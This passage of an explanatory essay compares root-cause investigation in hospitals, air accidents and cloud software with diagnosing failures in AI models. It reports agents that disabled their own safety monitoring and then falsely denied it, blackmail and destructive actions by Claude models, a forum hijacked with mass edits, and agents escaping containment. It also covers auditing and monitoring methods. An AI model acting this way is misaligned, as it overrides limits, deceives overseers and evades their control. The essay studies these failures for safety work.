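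Some fixes for models resemble the weaker remedies used in hospitals. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the ones it had failed is similar to retraining the staff involved, and it helped only modestly. Mythos 5 was given a reminder about its permitted targets, much like a warning sign, but the effect soon faded.

### Air accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, must investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). It can't order changes, so it issues recommendations and tracks the responses. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) shows that the acceptance rate stayed between 80% and 83% from 1988 to 2008. Its *Safety Recommendations* lists 67 recommendations closed as acceptable and 9 as unacceptable in 2025.

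InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* analysed 25 years of NTSB recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. It reports that nearly a quarter were either closed because the FAA's response was unacceptable or replaced with new ones after a later crash.

Even after a thorough investigation, recommendations can go unimplemented for months. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB finished its investigation about a year later, with 75 findings and 50 recommendations. Six months after that, some recommendations were still open, and the agency's chairwoman had to press for action on them (Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

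Only 63% of the 203 aviation accidents worldwide from 2019 to 2023 had a completed report, according to an industry review summarised in *Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) by IFALPA, a pilots' federation.

None of these figures measures how often air accident investigators are right. An accepted recommendation means somebody acted on a diagnosis, and investigators can seldom test a diagnosis by repeating the accident.

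### Automated tools for cloud software

Researchers can test a tool more directly on cloud software by causing a fault on purpose and seeing whether the tool finds it. A large online service usually consists of dozens of small programs that call one another. A fault in one can produce errors in several others, so the program that reports an error may not be the one that caused it.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a crude rule that picked the program with the most alerts as the cause. On four widely used benchmarks, the rule did as well as the leading tools or better, because the faulty program usually had the most conspicuous symptoms. They then built a harder set of 1,430 failures in an online ticketing system. Eleven leading tools ranked the right cause first in 21% of cases on average,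 and the best did so in 37%. The critic who deleted gendered words from the biographies had found a similar weakness in the test of SHIFT.

Language models have made such tools more capable. When the benchmark OpenRCA appeared, the best model solved about 11% of its 335 failures, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026). In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a half-hour of measurements from each failure and asked for details such as the faulty component, the type of fault and the time it began. The model got every detail right in 14.1% of cases. Its score rose to 35.9% when the researchers gave it rules about how particular faults show up in that system. They had derived these rules from labelled failures in a different installation of the same software.

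Knowledge of the system being investigated seems to matter more than general instructions on how to investigate. When Gopal and Krishnan removed a fixed five-step procedure from the prompt, the model solved 22 cases instead of 11, although this difference could be due to chance. An earlier diagnostic system had scored between 34% and 47% on OpenRCA's three datasets, but only 10% to 16% without its knowledge base.

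A correct answer may also rest on an incomplete investigation. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on 754 known faults in two systems and recorded which evidence each model collected. The best scores for naming both the component and the fault were 78% on the first system and 68% on the second. GPT-5 scored 68% on both, but for almost half of its correct answers it had not gathered all the evidence needed to confirm them. On the second system, it solved nearly nine in ten of the easy and medium faults but none of the hard ones. Several of these models date from 2025, so current ones would probably score higher.

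*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in another eleven models. On average, the models named at least one faulty program in 76.0% of cases, connected it to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5%, and identified the exact set of causes in only 20.7%.

These tools work on systems that people designed. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, the models even choose from a list of possible components and faults, which an investigator of a neural network doesn't have.

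### Whether a root cause exists

Some safety researchers object to the idea of a root cause. Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that a disaster in a well-defended system requires several small failures at once. Because each failure is necessary but not sufficient on its own, he thought it was a mistake to pick one as the root cause. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that investigators' choice of where to stop tracing back a chain of events is partly arbitrary. She prefers to ask why the controls that should have kept the system safe were inadequate.

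AHRQ's *Root Cause Analysis*, a guide from a US federal health agency, takes up the objection. It compares a hospital's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, in which an error reaches the patient only when the holes line up. Focusing on particular flaws can hide how the defences fit together, so some specialists prefer to call the method "systems analysis". Peerally and colleagues similarly object to the word "the" in "the root cause".

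This is a good argument against expecting one cause, but investigators can still find conditions worth correcting. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and searchers took nearly two years to find the wreckage. According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, the inquiry ended in 2012 and led to changes in aircraft components, flight recorders and pilot training. These changes didn't require investigators to decide which condition was the real cause.

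The IEC's definition already allows for several root causes, as in the auditing game. The objection to assuming a single cause applies more strongly to searching a network for one responsible feature. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised 20 persona features, the misbehaviour eventually returned through other features.

### The seven cases side by side

The table applies the five checks to each case. "Partly" covers a wide range, so the reason beside it matters more than the label.

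| Case | Reproduction | Alternatives | Causal test | Origin | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography classifier | Yes: the probe repeats its errors exactly | Yes: deleting gendered words confirms the shortcut | Mostly: ablation works, but the random control may be too weak | Known beforehand | Partly: the shortcut stays away only with the ablation in place during training |
| Edited facts | Partly: answers vary with wording, and most tests inserted errors | No: edits at other layers also work | Partly: restoring activations works, but the control fails | Not examined | Partly: paraphrases hold, synonyms and reversals often fail |
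| Medical triage | Partly: one baseline answer per case | No: a scoring fault explains about half the misses | Weak: steering beat a random vector at one strength | Unknown | Not shown: no results for benign cases |
| Auditing game | Yes: auditors could query the model at will | Yes: but the builders ran the decisive test | Partly: switching features off and on changed one behaviour | Found by three of four teams | Not tested |
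| Emergent misalignment | Yes: many groups, though rates depend on the measure | Mostly: researchers separated it from incoherence | Mostly: works in both directions, but some misbehaviour remains | Data known beforehand, origin of the feature uncertain | Partly: returns with certain prompts or longer training |
| Odd behaviour in Claude models | Mixed: good for blackmail, few transcripts for language switching | Mostly: researchers rejected several, but not all | Partly: steering in both directions for destructive actions only | Partly: matching data for language switching, a likely gap for blackmail | Blackmail only: absent from the test, which models may recognise |
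| Security incidents | Yes: in simulation | Partly: an innocent mistake is unlikely to explain everything | Partly: edits to the context work, no test of internal features | Found for the open connection, not for the conduct | Partly: new monitors, but newer models still misbehave in simulation |

Most of the failures are easy to reproduce. The gaps are mainly in the last two columns, which require investigators to look beyond the finished model, at its training or its behavior in new situations. Hospitals have similar trouble with recurrence.

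The rows with the strongest causal evidence come from failures that researchers caused themselves. They planted the shortcut in the biography classifier and the objective in the auditing game, and they supplied the bad data that led to emergent misalignment. Only the auditing game required investigators to find the responsible data themselves. Nobody intended the missed emergencies, the odd behaviour in Claude or the conduct in the security incidents, and their causes are less certain. The editing experiments fall in between, because the models had learned the facts naturally but researchers usually chose the new answers.

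Access to training made more difference than model size. Basu and colleagues studied models that others had built and did not examine how training had produced the missed emergencies. Anthropic could search its own training data, and in the language-switching case it found examples that matched its prediction. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, because the failures are reproducible in both the tiny model used for the biography classifier and the security incidents, which involved some of Anthropic's most capable models.

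In most of the cases, the repair depended only loosely on the diagnosis. Ablating gender features directly used a diagnosis, but training on balanced data worked about as well. Edits to facts succeeded in layers that tracing had not selected. Anthropic found its best remedy for blackmail by experimenting with training data, without looking inside the model. The best example of a repair that needed an internal diagnosis is the penalty on persona features, which worked much better than a penalty on random features, at least in shorter training runs. After the security incidents, Anthropic added monitors to address the open connection, whose cause it understood, and left the models' conduct to other measures.

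### What one diagnosis costs

Investigating a model need not take more staff time than an ordinary inquiry. The hospital in Kellogg and colleagues' study typically assigned six to eight people, who met once or twice and finished within 30 to 60 days. In Anthropic's exercises, one auditor took two hours to identify three sabotaging models among five, and one researcher found the crucial documents in the auditing game after 90 minutes. The security incidents took longer to investigate. Anthropic published its first account a week after finding three of them and replaced its diagnosis in September, after roughly two months.

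These times do not include preparing the tools. Wang and colleagues' search for persona features used an SAE with 2.1 million features, and a natural language autoencoder requires further training of two copies of the model under study. Developers can reuse these tools for many diagnoses of the same model but may need new ones for the next model.

Experiments on the prompt need only computation. CHIVE's 30 runs for each version of a prompt, with 10 to 15 edits per behaviour, add up to:

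runs = 30 × (1 + number of edits) = 330 to 480

Repeating a run hundreds of times is practical when each run produces one short answer. A run like Mythos 5's, with about 1,880 actions, would take far more compute to repeat that often, so Anthropic mostly replayed a few turns from selected points.

Tracing a failure to its origin costs most, because the direct test is to train the model again without the suspected data. Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next, so a single comparison may mislead. With k suspected sources and r repeats of each condition, including the unchanged one, the number of training runs is

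(k + 1) × r

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for blackmail. Training the model without each suspected source in turn, plus a baseline with nothing removed, would take 12 runs if each condition were run three times. Few developers would do that with a large model, which helps explain why so many answers in the origin column are partial. Experiments on smaller models or shorter stages of training cost less but may not reproduce the failure.

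Outside researchers also need access, which money alone can't always buy. They can ablate and steer any model whose weights are public, but they often can't see its training data. For the leading closed models, they need the developer's permission to do any of this. Even METR's wide access to Anthropic's records depended on an agreement with the company.

### How far automation helps

AI agents greatly reduce the staff time that investigations take. AuditBench involved 11,648 investigations, far more than a team of people could have carried out. Making the agents accurate is harder. In the original auditing game, a single run of Anthropic's agent succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%.

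If the runs had succeeded or failed independently, four of them would have been enough to include a right answer about that often:

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁴ = 0.43

Pooling many runs should therefore have worked better than it did. Perhaps the agents made the same mistakes, or their findings included the right answer but it did not stand out, as happened with the agent's summary in the test with three saboteurs.

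Automation is further along at finding failures than at explaining them. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using AI models to search ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsens. Such conversations are about twice as likely to contain a violation of the company's published rules for its models. The system then groups the problems by theme. Developers can use these groups to see which failures are common and worth investigating, but the system doesn't look for causes inside the model or in its training.

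### How many failures get an inquiry

No one knows how many AI failures occur, so no one can calculate what share is investigated, but the published cases suggest that it is small. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026), OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. In The Foretellix CTO Blog's *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a specialist in testing chips and self-driving vehicles called two of the July reports "unusually candid".

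A developer can report a failure candidly without knowing its cause. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that this might be harmless persistence taken too far, but that it had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026). In terms of IEC's five steps, the company had established what happened but had not found the cause.

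Developers also decide which cases to publish. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language forum and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. The public learned of this from outside researchers and the press. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had not disclosed the incident because the behaviour was similar to cases it had already shared. OpenAI added that standards for sharing such incidents were overdue. Similar cases are valuable for root-cause analysis because they can reveal a common cause or show that an earlier fix has failed.

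Public collections of AI incidents contain little about causes. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI post. METR notes that the published material is often very limited. The OECD runs a wider incident monitor, but its entry on the OpenAI breaches, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), is a short AI-generated summary of press coverage.

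Even a developer that searches its own records has to concentrate on the worst cases. Anthropic closely studied only three of its four security incidents.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) sets out the new focus on safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to obtain, but translating internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitoring its deployed models, though the team considers them too unreliable to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025, which one of its researchers explained in the talk *Our Pivot To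 Pragmatic Interpretability*.

The change makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm soon. A monitor can stop a dangerous action before anyone knows why the model attempted it. In the safety engineers' ranking, a monitor is a guard, which is better than a warning but leaves the hazard in place.

Better monitoring won't necessarily bring better root-cause explanations. In the CHIVE tests, tools that turn activations into text didn't help to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Developers who repair a model by training it further therefore have more reason to test whether the failure recurs in unfamiliar situations.

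### What engineers have that model developers lack

Engineers know what each part of a machine is for, so an investigator can compare a broken part with its drawing and permitted load, or a line of code with its specification. Developers describe how a whole model should behave in documents such as Claude's constitution, but nobody has specified what a given layer or feature should do, so an investigator can find that a feature is active without knowing whether it should be.

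Engineers can also apply lessons from one case to the next. A weakness in one aircraft is likely to be present in others of the same design, and the NTSB has issued more than 15,800 recommendations since 1967. Gopal and Krishnan's rules worked in a second installation because it had the same structure as the first. Features are harder to catalogue because even two SAEs trained on the same model can produce different ones, and a new model has new weights. A catalogue of training errors and the behaviour they lead to might last longer. It could include the half-translated examples that Anthropic suspects made Claude switch languages.

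The investigators also differ in independence. The NTSB neither builds nor regulates aircraft, whereas Anthropic had to judge the effects of its own training decisions in the security incidents. The inquiries by METR and the UK's AI Security Institute partly substitute for an independent investigator. Peerally and colleagues found the danger of lacking one in hospitals, where local teams may stop at a cause that suits everybody.

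### What model developers have that accident investigators lack

A developer can copy a failed model exactly and run it as often as the budget allows. On a live cloud system, the same fault can unfold differently each time, so Wang, Yu and colleagues recorded what the diagnostic tools would return during each failure. Every agent could then investigate the same failure. A developer who has a model's weights and the transcript already has most of an equivalent record.

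However, the copy doesn't include the outside world. Anthropic's longer replays of the security incidents used invented results, so they may have differed from the real events in ways that affected what the models did.

Developers can also record every activation, while air investigators depend on what the flight recorders stored. Even an activation that nobody can interpret is useful, because researchers can use activation patching without knowing what the copied activation represents.

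Rerunning training is harder than rerunning a finished model, but saved snapshots reduce the computation needed. For example, Anthropic could compare two branches of Mythos 5's training without repeating the stages before they split.
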